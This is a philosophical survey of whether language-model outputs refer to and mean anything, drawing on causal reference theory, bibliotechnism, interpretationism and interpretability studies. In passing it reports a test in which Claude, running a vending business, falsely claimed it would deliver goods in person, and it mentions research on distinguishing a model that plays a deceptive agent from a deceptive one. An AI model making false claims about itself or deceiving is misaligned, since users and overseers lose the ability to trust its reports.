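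But in the bank's case, a particular Samuel filled in a form, and the bank's computer took the name from it. The designers' general aim of producing true sentences doesn't connect "Peano" to Peano in the same way, and they may never have heard of him. Wheeler suggests that ChatGPT treats names more or less as Searle's description theory says people do, but that view faces the argument from error again. If the only information a model had under "Peano" was that he proved incompleteness, the name would refer to Gödel, and the false sentence "Peano proved incompleteness" would be true. Wheeler also agrees that an accidental duplicate of a language model, with no training on human writing, would not produce truths. So even on his view the history of the text matters, and it explains better than the designers' aims why a particular name refers to a particular man.

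A more radical response is to deny that reference requires deferential intentions. Pepp (2025) takes this approach in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, beginning from Kripke's and Keith Donnellan's criticisms of description theories. Ostertag notes that Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch have also denied that deference is essential, even for people. Anyone who drops the requirement needs another explanation of the aardvark case. An obvious one is that the owner started a second chain by giving the name to a new bearer. A speaker who doesn't do this would then continue the old chain by default, and so would a model.

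Others keep deference but require belonging to a community rather than having a particular intention. On this view, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "weak deference" and attribute to Mandelkern and Linzen, a word has its conventional meaning when its user acquired it by interacting with a community that uses it with that meaning. This fits children well, and probably chatbots too, if training on a community's writing and then exchanging messages with its members counts as interaction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that acquiring a word from a community does not determine which of the word's several uses a speaker has in mind.

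Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, replace Kripke's chain with a different causal relation. They discuss AI systems in general, and their main example is SmartCredit, which assesses people's creditworthiness. Some of the information such a system stores under one person's name may be about someone else. To explain whom its output is about, they use the idea of a mental file, a store of information associated with a name. The file is about the *dominant causal source* of its information, which may not be what the information describes accurately. A file full of falsehoods about Peano can still be about Peano if he is the source of most of it.

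The idea comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who wanted to explain how a name's reference can change without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and now names an island, because people who misunderstood the name gathered their information from the island. Kripke's causal chain of uses seems to lead back to the mainland, but the island is the dominant source of what people now associate with the name.

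The two theories can disagree about Luke. Suppose the writer of his one-sentence article had been reading about Gödel's proof and typed the wrong name. The information in Luke's file then came from Gödel. If that makes Gödel the file's dominant source, Luke's message is true, though nearly everyone would call it false. For a model trained on a large part of the internet, the disagreement hardly matters in the case of Peano, because most of what people have written under his name, such as reports of his axioms and his career in Turin, came from facts about him.

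Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model has anything like a file. They also argue more generally that having a dominant cause doesn't make something a representation, since most effects represent nothing. This would be a serious difficulty for someone who wanted to build reference from causes alone, but less so for someone who says that the training text already refers and that the model's words continue its use.

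### Whether a word's history explains what it refers to

Ostertag doubts that history explains reference even for people. He argues that an explanation has to cite something that makes a difference. Suppose someone asks why John has paresis, which only people with untreated syphilis can develop, when José and Maryan don't. Saying that John had untreated syphilis answers the question if the other two didn't have it, but not if all three did.

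The history of "water" passes this test as an explanation of why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since English speakers have dealt with H₂O and never with XYZ. But it fails to explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than to *oxygen*. Whenever people have used the word around H₂O, oxygen has also been present, so the word's history connects it to both.

Chemists don't apply the word "water" only to pure samples of H₂O. They also ask for glasses of drinking water, and even in the laboratory the purity they have in mind varies with the experiment. If ordinary speakers defer to chemists, they have to defer to just the right set of the chemists' uses, and Ostertag doubts that anyone can explain how they do so without mentioning beliefs or intentions.

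The same problem arises for people's names. People who met Peano also saw his beard, so the history of the name "Peano" leads back to both. Presumably the name refers to the man because the people who first used it were thinking of him as a person, which would mean that minds were needed to give the name its reference.

This is a good objection to the claim that history alone *creates* reference. It has less force against the claim that a model *inherits* reference, because people had settled what "Peano" and "water" refer to long before any model trained on those words. A model doesn't have to settle again whether the name is for the man or his beard, any more than Luke does. Ostertag accepts that a model's outputs could in principle refer if models had referential intentions or if deference were not essential, but he doubts that either condition holds. So his argument refutes the version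 of inherited reference on which a word's history is enough, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about deferential intentions.

### The internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object to the idea that words have connections to things in the world. As internalists, they hold that a word is something like an instruction that the mind uses to build thoughts from its own concepts. In their view, it is people who refer to things, so the words in Luke's message don't refer to anything, just as the ants' trail doesn't. The message seems to be about Peano because its reader thinks about him when it arrives.

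They also argue that the causal theory covers only a small part of language. It suits names and perhaps words for natural kinds, but it is hard to say what a causal chain for "democracy" or "love" would lead back to. "Here" and "us" depend on a speaker's location and intentions, and a language model has no obvious location. The point is fair, because "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" is false only if "proved" and "incompleteness" have meanings too, and a chain leading back to Peano doesn't supply those. Koch thinks the causal theory extends to many general terms, but a defender of inherited reference doesn't need it to cover every word. She can say that other words got their meanings from human speakers in some other way, and that models inherit those meanings too.

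Baggio and Murphy's argument from tokens is weaker. They point out that GPT-4's tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and that "lessness" isn't the kind of thing that has a history of use. But a name can refer even though its individual letters don't, so if the output contains the name "Peano", it doesn't matter how many pieces the system assembled it from.

Baggio and Murphy think it matters whether a chatbot's words refer to anything. If "Peano" in a chatbot's biography of Peano referred to nobody, readers could not say that its true parts were true and its false parts false. The claim that he taught in Bologna, for example, would be false only on some reader's interpretation. They therefore suggest, as a compromise, that models' outputs do not refer but are about whatever they would be about if people had written them. A model could then write a summary about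 electrons, although neither the model nor its words would refer to them.

This gives people a way to check the biography, but the check relies on the same facts that the causal theory uses. If a person had written the biography, it would be about Giuseppe Peano, because English speakers have used "Peano" to refer to him. An internalist explains this by what goes on in the speakers' minds, and an externalist explains it by a chain that connects the speakers to Peano, but both would send a fact-checker to the same records.

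### Names that many people share

Millions of people are called Muhammad. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has just one vector for the name, however many people the name stands for in the training text. This leaves two possible results, neither of them acceptable. If none of these people is the vector's dominant source, the name refers to nobody. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the dominant source, a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer.

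Their premise is true only of the vector the model starts with. Attention soon gives "Muhammad" different vectors in a boxing report and a bank letter, and the difference might track which person is relevant. In the credit example, the name probably doesn't come from the training text. The customer typed it, or the system retrieved it from his bank record, and the chain runs through that record to him, as it does for the two Samuels.

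Context could select which person a name refers to, but the name's chain of past uses doesn't make that selection. Rhee (2026) makes this criticism of the theory in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, while accepting that models can inherit reference. "Paris" has one chain that leads to the capital of France and another that leads to a town in Texas. Models can usually tell the two apart, and the history of the word doesn't explain how. Rhee proposes that each use of a name draws on a whole pattern of associated descriptions, inferences and corrections, which a model stores in numerical form.

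Context sometimes fails to settle whom a name refers to. If a chatbot outputs "Tom Jones was born in Wales" with no relevant context, the sentence could be about the singer or anyone else with that name. When a person says it, her intention usually determines which one she means. If models have no such intentions, there may be no fact about which Tom Jones the sentence concerns, and so no fact about whether it is true. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that models' words may have a good deal of this indeterminacy because their training text comes from many communities, and add that people's words have some too. This is a real weakness of the theory, but it affects sentences whose context leaves open who is being named, unlike an answer about the history of logic that mentions "Peano".

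### Reference without accuracy

If a chatbot's names have inherited their reference, the output "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" is false because "Peano" refers to Giuseppe Peano, who did not prove it. If "Peano" instead meant "whoever proved incompleteness", it would refer to Gödel and the sentence would be true. Similarly, when a chatbot invents a prison sentence or gives a wrong date of death, the output is wrong about a particular person, and a reader can discover the error by looking that person up.

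The theory gives no reason to expect the output to be right. Kripke designed it to explain how people who know almost nothing about someone, or have heard only falsehoods, can still talk about him. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano just as a historian's does, but everything Luke says about him based on his article is false. A model trained on the same article could have inherited both the name's reference and the article's mistake.

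## Sentences and names that no person wrote first

A chain of use may explain why "Peano" refers to Peano in a chatbot's output, but referring to him is not enough to make a claim about him. For example, "Arithmetic Peano of proved incompleteness the" contains the right words but makes no claim. If a model copied a whole sentence from its training text, one could say that it passed on the author's claim along with the words, but models routinely output sentences that nobody wrote before.

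In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) try to explain how a new sentence could still get its meaning from old ones under a view they call bibliotechnism. On this view, language models transmit what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Bibliotechnism builds on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a "cultural technology", like libraries and printing presses.

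When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her inscription has what Lederman and Mahowald call basic meaning. They stipulate that only agents, which have beliefs, desires and intentions, can produce inscriptions with basic meaning. The same name in a copy of her book has derivative meaning, because it gets its meaning through a causal link to what she wrote. So if bibliotechnism is true, any meaning in a model's output must be derivative.

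### From a photocopier to a language model

Suppose a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a malfunctioning photocopier and gets copied. The copy still refers to Shakespeare, and the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" still gives his year of birth, although nobody meant to copy it. A simple program that chose each word by looking up the previous 999 words in its source text would do much the same. A passage that long would normally occur only once in the source, so the program could only keep copying it.

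If a program copies single words at random, each word in its output has a causal link to a word that somebody wrote, so "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet. The output is nearly always gibberish, but in rare cases it will be "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald judge that even then the string as a whole means nothing, because the words are in that order only by luck.

A third program takes a sentence a person wrote and replaces its names with other names from the program's source text. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if nobody has ever written it. It could also turn "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" into the chatbot's sentence about Peano. The name and the rest of the sentence come from different places, but the program keeps the original author's grammatical structure.

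Lederman and Mahowald describe this program as causally sensitive to the structure of its source. They offer a rough test for such sensitivity to any feature, though they don't claim that passing it is either necessary or sufficient:

1. If the source text had the feature, would the output reliably have it?
2. If the source text lacked the feature, would the output reliably lack it?

The name-swapping program passes the test for grammatical structure because it keeps grammatical sentences grammatical and scrambled ones scrambled. The random copier fails because its output is scrambled regardless of the source's word order.

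Lederman and Mahowald argue that a modern language model's new sentences have derivative meaning because the model reuses meaningful words and arranges them in a way that is causally sensitive to the intelligibility of its training text. A string is intelligible in English if and only if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of English. They use intelligibility rather than grammar as the standard because a grammatical sentence can mean nothing, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". An intelligible sentence needn't be true, so "Shakespeare was born in 2023" qualifies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye dispute that models are sensitive to intelligibility in this way.

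On this account, it matters whether the low-level process reliably preserves the high-level feature, not that the model learned by predicting one token at a time. A photocopier, for example, responds only to patterns of ink, but its copies still contain words.

The account explains how a chatbot's sentence about Peano could be false rather than meaningless. But it weakens the comparison with a library, because a library contains only claims that somebody has made, while even the name-swapping program can produce a new one. A sentence can therefore get its meaning from earlier writing without getting its information there.

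### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald think new names are harder to explain than new sentences. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts under the new name so that they could guess who it was. The output described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name clearly refers to Robespierre.

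Copying can't explain how "Marion Starlight" could refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the training text contained no earlier use from which the name could inherit its reference. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem.

An early version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper also describes a model that writes code for a new picture in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams, then names parts of the picture and uses those names to describe how it will look. Robespierre appears by name in the training text, but the parts of the picture did not exist until the model wrote the code. Lederman and Mahowald did not run an experiment on this case, but they cited earlier work in which models generated and manipulated pictures through code.

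Even if "Marion Starlight" is only shorthand for "whoever did all these things", the descriptions leave room for doubt about whom the name refers to. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just was also born in the 18th century, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died on the guillotine on the same day as Robespierre. If the output had added that Starlight was born in 1767, the sentence would be true of Saint-Just but false of Robespierre, who was born in 1758. We would have to know which man the name referred to before we could call the sentence an error. If a person had set the puzzle, the name would refer to whomever she had in mind.

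### Whether someone else's intention could fix the name

A bibliotechnist can't appeal to the model's intentions, but might appeal to those of people who helped produce the output or who read it. One suggestion is that the people who rate a model's answers in post-training supply the missing intentions. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models without this training can also follow instructions to some extent, so the training is unlikely to make a radical difference to whether a model's words refer to anything.

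Another suggestion, close to Wheeler's view, is that the designers' intentions are enough to make a model's text meaningful, as they are for a thermometer's readings. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to serve as a chatbot, and that it would be odd if only the second team's model could produce meaningful text.

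The user is a better candidate, since she asked for the new name and may intend it to refer to whoever the output describes. Lederman and Mahowald think the name in the reply would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had happened to produce the same prompt. This intuition is not much firmer than the claim it is meant to support. A more serious difficulty is that the user asked for a name for whomever the model picked, so her intention determines whom the name refers to only if something in the model counts as having picked Robespierre rather than Saint-Just.

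Lederman and Mahowald find an appeal to readers most promising. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever had already proposed that the meaning of newly generated text depends on what someone could learn by reading it. But the ants' trail is as easy to read as Luke's message, so a theory based on readers needs some other way to explain why only the message means something.

A bibliotechnist could also accept that models' ordinary sentences have derivative meaning but deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this option. Denying reference seems to matter little in guessing games, but a chatbot that writes software invents names for functions and files all the time and uses them to report what it has changed. If the names referred to nothing, a report that a new function handles leap years correctly could not be true or false.

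### Interpretationism

This becomes simpler if the model itself intended to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, as a person might when inventing a nickname. Lederman and Mahowald take this possibility seriously because of interpretationism, a view they associate with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well.

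Roughly, a hypothesis explains behaviour well if it is sufficiently simpler than its rivals and predicts behaviour accurately enough in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. An apple doesn't want to fall, because gravity explains its fall at least as simply and predicts more. But explaining why someone bought a coffee in terms of her cells would be far more complicated than saying she wanted one, and little more accurate.

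Lederman and Mahowald apply this to a model given the information that Lu is a professor of French history. Asked about Lu, the model may output that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. One could in principle explain these outputs by the model's weights and training text, but it is much easier to explain them by saying that the model believes Lu is a French history professor. The method can work even when the output is a hallucination. If the model outputs, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, one can predict that it will also output that Lu's office is in Cambridge.

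Interpretationism doesn't require consciousness or any particular kind of internal state, so its defenders don't have to find a belief inside the model. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who has some confidence in interpretationism should treat novel reference as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They don't claim to have proved interpretationism itself.

How much evidence depends on where one starts. Suppose a reader gives interpretationism a 30 per cent chance of being true. She thinks the chance that models have intentions is 50 per cent if it is true and 10 per cent if it isn't. Her overall estimate is:

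0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22

If the Starlight output raises the 50 per cent to 80 and changes nothing else, her estimate becomes:

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

She should be more confident than before, but someone who was sure that interpretationism is false would have no reason to change her mind.

### "It answered my question"

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach a stronger conclusion, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from more ordinary evidence, such as the observation that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it, and add assumptions about how mental states and abilities depend on one another. They say the argument doesn't presuppose functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do.

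Cappelen and Dever say the common reply that ChatGPT is just autocomplete commits the "just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is made of dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is *just* linen and cotton and has no value. They also argue that strange mistakes don't show that ChatGPT lacks a mind, since children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that children have minds.

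Both points are good replies to sceptics, but the positive argument depends on the opening observation that ChatGPT answers questions. People also say that an encyclopedia article answered their question, though the article understood nothing. If "answered" has that sense, the observation is hard to dispute but doesn't show understanding or belief. If it has a sense that requires understanding, a sceptic will deny that anyone has observed ChatGPT answering a question. Cappelen and Dever think that the sceptic begs the question by excluding understanding from what needs explaining, but treating understanding as something one can simply observe is no more neutral.

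One can also hold that a model's words have meaning without attributing mental states to the model. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, uses the philosopher David Kaplan's distinction between subjectivist and consumerist semantics. In subjectivist semantics, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them, while in consumerist semantics they get it from the language being used. Pepp thinks that human language has both kinds of meaning and that a model's output has only the second. This would explain why a chatbot's sentence about Peano is meaningful, since "Peano" and "proved" were already English words. It explains less about "Marion Starlight", because English had no such name for Robespierre.

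### Role-play and fiction

Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommend thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, so that people can talk about what the character believes and wants without attributing beliefs and desires to the model. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, finds this useful for explaining some of chatbots' odder statements. When Anthropic tested a version of its model Claude as the manager of a vending machine business, the model generated a statement that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

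Shevlin objects that role-play normally involves an actor. If an actor plays an angry man, the actor's real intentions can explain the performance. If a chatbot has no intentions, something else has to explain why treating it as a character with beliefs works so well. Shevlin considers a comparison with exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a picture or text after seeing only a fragment of it. The result can make sense although no single person is its author. Shevlin thinks the comparison suits pretrained models better than today's chatbots, which have more stable characters, take in new information and work with other systems.

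In the Starlight case, the difference between playing a role and having an intention may have testable consequences. A model playing someone who has chosen a historical figure need not have settled on one itself. Researchers could stop the output after the description, continue the conversation from there a hundred times, and ask each time who Starlight was. If the answer was almost always Robespierre, the hypothesis that the model had settled on him would predict the answers well. If Saint-Just came up half the time, there might be no fact about whom the name referred to. The results would not show whether being settled in this way amounts to an intention. Dung and Thormann (2026) address the more general question of what evidence could distinguish a model that plays a deceptive agent from one that is a deceptive agent.

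*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats learning from a chatbot as learning from fiction. People can learn about whaling from a novel whose narrator never existed, and they might likewise learn about the French Revolution by reading a chatbot's output as if someone had written it. On this view, the name "Marion Starlight" poses no special problem, because readers can imagine a speaker who gave Robespierre that name.

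Lederman and Mahowald object to fictionalism on the grounds that the output appears meaningful, which is some evidence that it is. This evidence is weak, since a fictionalist also expects the output to appear meaningful. Their photocopier example supports a better argument. Anyone who accepts that an accidental photocopy is meaningful already accepts that text can inherit meaning without a new intention, and so has less need to treat a chatbot's ordinary sentences as fiction. That argument doesn't cover newly invented names, for which fictionalism remains a serious alternative.

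### Inconsistent answers and cheap beliefs

If a chatbot credits Peano when asked who proved incompleteness, but credits Gödel when asked for a history of the theorem, attributing either belief to it helps us predict little. Lederman and Mahowald accept that a model that was radically inconsistent on every subject would have no beliefs, but they think a model can have beliefs despite some local inconsistency. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) likewise examines both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

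Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how far such inconsistency goes. They inferred a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and checked whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. They found that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and that more capable models were generally more predictable. This is good evidence against the claim that models' answers are too unstable for interpretationism to apply, though it doesn't show that interpretationism is true.

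A critic may still think interpretationism makes beliefs too easy to have. One can predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger. Dennett accepted such descriptions, and he denied that beliefs were therefore mere useful fictions, because he thought the descriptions picked out real patterns in behaviour. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's "beliefs" are confined to the game, whereas a language model's belief-like states cover almost every subject and can combine to guide what it does. He also suggests belief comes in degrees along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence and how freely it can be used in reasoning. A model's states could then be more like human beliefs than a chess computer's are, without being just like human beliefs.

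The critic may instead follow Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs require internal representations with a particular structure. On Fodor's view, a system could behave exactly as if it had beliefs without having any. Shevlin answers that how we define a kind can depend on what we want to study. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different types of cell, yet biologists count both as having vision. Beliefs might similarly have one structure in people and another in language models. His argument allows that models could have beliefs, but it doesn't establish that models and people share a kind of state worth calling belief.

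Even if the critic is wrong, the model's intention in the Starlight case may, under interpretationism, amount to little more than using the name consistently for Robespierre and continuing to do so when questioned. That might be enough to make a birth date of 1767 an error, but it may not be the kind of intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye think words need.

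## The argument that outputs are meaningless without a speaker's intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that ordinary words need a speaker's intentions just as much as invented names like "Marion Starlight" do. Their argument is:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right kind of intentions.
2. Language models do not have intentions of that kind.
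3. Therefore, the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

If they are right, "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" isn't false when a chatbot outputs it, but meaningless.

### Bats, glasses and boots

Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". "Bat" could mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that Sita's intention determines which she has said is stuck. To argue that context does not determine this, they suppose that Sita thinks she sees an animal, but everyone around her can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. They expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, although her sentence would be true if "bat" meant what her listeners took it to mean.

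Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most readers take Maya to be wearing her own glasses. But if Sita needs her red glasses to see far away, readers would naturally take "she" to be Sita. Given a different background story, Maya could be wearing Sita's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that only the speaker's intention can select one of these readings, so if a model outputs the two sentences without any intention, no fact determines which reading is correct.

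These cases might show only that a model's *ambiguous* words are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that every word has many possible meanings, because sounds and marks get their meaning only from conventions, which vary from place to place. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car's trunk in Britain. On their view, a speaker has to be using one set of conventions, and which set she is using depends on her beliefs about what the words mean and her intention to express something with them.

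This step is less convincing than the cases about bats and glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves say that Sita can't use "boot" to mean part of a car when talking to Canadians in Toronto, since she has no reason to expect them to understand her. So the setting helps select the convention, and it might do the same when a Canadian asks a chatbot about footwear.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only *implicit* intentions, which small children can have. Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat. If a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", that connection is her implicit intention to talk about the animal. This makes their first premise easier to accept, but it also means that researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether anything plays a similar role.

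### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, but argue that words can have their ordinary meanings without them. They support this with examples of human mistakes. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may accidentally say "Rats belong to the family Felidae". Her statement is false and would lose her the point in a quiz, because "rats" did not mean cats even though she intended to talk about cats. In another example, a doctor accidentally texts a nurse a message meant for the doctor's child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." A nurse who then tests a patient at four can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

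As in Kripke's example of Smith and Jones, the words mean something different from what the speaker had in mind. But these cases are weaker evidence that words can have meaning without any intention behind them, since both speakers intended to say something in English.

Stone and Stojnić also offer a different explanation of which word a speaker has used. "Racket" is two words, one for sports equipment and one for noise, with separate histories. On their account, a person has used whichever word her speech system selected from her mental vocabulary. That is usually the word she intended, but sometimes the system selects the wrong one, as when someone says "tennis bat" for "tennis racket". This explains the judgement about Sita equally well, because her speech system presumably selected the word for the animal. Sita's case therefore does not show that an intention is needed.

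Stone and Stojnić appeal to rules of discourse to explain what pronouns refer to. In "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", people hear a mistake, as though "her" had to refer to Reagan, even when they know the speaker meant Thatcher. The likely reason is a rule that a pronoun in a parallel clause refers to whoever occupies the same position in the previous clause. But such rules often allow more than one reading, because they depend on how the clauses connect. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz pokes Phil if she is reacting to the tickling, and Stanley if the sentence compares what Phil and Liz did. Stone and Stojnić treat these as two structures with the same wording. Something must still determine which structure a speaker or a model has produced.

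### Whether tokenisation hides the words

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even implicit intentions, partly because models process tokens rather than words. A common method of making tokens starts with single characters and repeatedly merges strings that often occur together. For English text, this produces tokens such as "ee" and "ea", which aren't units of meaning. They conclude that information about which strings are meaningful is lost before the model starts processing the text. They add that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and cannot detect which it has been given.

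A program can turn tokens back into the original text, but tokenisation hides the boundaries between meaningful units, so the model has to infer which tokens belong together. Stone and Stojnić point out that listeners have a similar task, because "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound the same.

An experiment suggests that models can do this. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) replaced pairs of unrelated words in recipes and children's stories with a single invented word, such as "structalade" for both "structure" and "marmalade", and trained small models from scratch on the altered text. Although the tokeniser split the invented words into smaller pieces, the models' internal states still differed between the two meanings. They did not differ in this way when the invented word replaced two similar words, as "papango" replaced "papaya"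 and "mango".

The point about proteins and brain scans proves little. A neuron also receives the same kind of electrical pulse whether a person hears speech or rain, and nobody concludes from this that people can't understand speech.

### One vector for "bat"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket, so nothing in the model could make the word mean the animal rather than the cricket bat. As with "Muhammad", the vector is the same only at the start, before attention adds information from the context.

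Several teams have measured how much context changes a model's vector for a word. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, gave three models pairs of sentences that used a word in two senses, such as "mouse" for the animal and for the computer device. They measured the cosine distance between the word's two vectors, which is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of the models, the median distance for words whose two senses are unrelated was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle layers and 0.42 in the late layers.

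They also copied a word's vector from one sentence into the other and let the model continue. When they did this in the late layers, about 95 per cent of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the vector came from. This is unsurprising, because few layers remain to undo the change. The middle layers are more informative, and the match there was still between 66 and 79 per cent for words with unrelated meanings.

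However, a distance between two vectors need not mean a difference in *sense*. In these models, a word's vector can reflect context only from the words before it. One of the test sentences began "The bank of the river", so the vector for "bank" could not reflect the river. Scott and colleagues ruled out word order as the whole explanation by comparing sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", but different openings could still account for some of the distance.

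Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) deal with this problem better in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* by comparing uses of a word in the same sense with uses in different senses. Across nine models, a word activated more similar sets of neurons when its sense stayed the same. They also found that in GPT-2, under 1 per cent of neurons responded very differently to a word's two senses. A classifier that used only these neurons identified the sense 91 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for randomly chosen neurons. When they disabled the neurons for one sense, the model got worse at predicting text that used the word in that sense, while its predictions for the other sense changed little.

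The same study also gives some support to Hattiangadi and Schoubye. A word used in two senses activated more similar neurons than two synonyms did, so much of what a model encodes about "bat" is about the word itself, whatever it means. But their argument depends on the stronger claim that nothing in the model separates the senses, which is false. *Perturbation* (2026) also found separate representations for four senses of "square", including the shape, the company and the town square, and showed that the differences affect how a model learns.

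If a model outputs "A bat is stuck in the window" with no earlier text, the word "A" gives it no reason to distinguish the animal from the sports equipment when it outputs "bat". There may then be no fact about what the sentence is about, as with "Tom Jones was born in Wales". If the user has just asked what is flapping about in the attic, the model can use that question to distinguish the two senses before it outputs "bat".

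### Training to predict, and the capital of Texas

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that, because training rewards a model for predicting tokens, any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens go together, and any implicit intention it has is to predict the next one. In their example, you ask Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She thinks of the two places, remembers that the F train stops near both, and tells you to take it. They say a model does nothing like this, because all it can remember is how likely some tokens are to occur with others.

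This inference from training to ability is the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) also provide direct evidence, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, about how one model answers a question rather like Sita's. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They built a simplified copy of the model from "features", patterns of activity that people can often interpret, and traced which features affected which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, although the word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The Texas features then combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

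The researchers then tested this explanation on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin alongside the two-step route.

This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step, as Sita does, rather than just looking up which word usually follows "Dallas". But this example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures a small part of what the model does.

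The experiment does not show that the Texas features are *about* Texas. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the features are just more numbers that people interpret as standing for Texas. This is a serious reply, but in making it they would give up the claim that the model's processing is nothing like Sita's. The remaining question is what makes an internal state about something, and that question also applies to the states of Sita's brain.

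### Random sampling

The last reason is that chatbots choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the system raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose a model gives "Austin" a probability of 90 per cent and "Houston" 10. At a temperature of 0.7, which is near the values Hattiangadi and Schoubye report as typical, the probabilities become about 96 and 4. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "Austin" approaches 100 per cent.

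Hattiangadi and Schoubye contrast this with Sita, who may word her answer in many ways that all express the same belief, whereas a model's options can contradict one another. But randomness can't be what makes the outputs meaningless, because an engineer can remove it by setting the temperature to zero, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye presumably wouldn't accept that this gives the outputs meaning. Human speech has some randomness too, as slips of the tongue show.

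The contrast matters more when a model gives two answers equal probability. If the two answers are Peano and Gödel as the person who proved incompleteness, only chance explains why the output names Peano, and nothing in the model corresponds to the belief that would lead Luke to name him. The objection therefore works against some outputs, but not against those where the model consistently gives one answer a much higher probability.

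### Which intentions models might still lack

Models can separate words and senses, and the facts about training and sampling don't show that models lack implicit intentions. A more demanding version of the premise still stands. Stone and Stojnić point out that a communicative intention, as the philosopher Paul Grice described it, is an intention to change what someone thinks by getting her to recognise that intention. Post-training rewards a model for producing text that people tend to rate highly, which is not the same as getting a particular idea across to a particular person. Forming an intention also commits a person to a course of action, and it is unclear whether anything in a model creates such a commitment.

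Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit", were active before the line began. Changing these features changed how the line ended. They found this in about half the poems they examined. But settling on a word is not the same as intending to tell someone something, and here features for more than one word were active.

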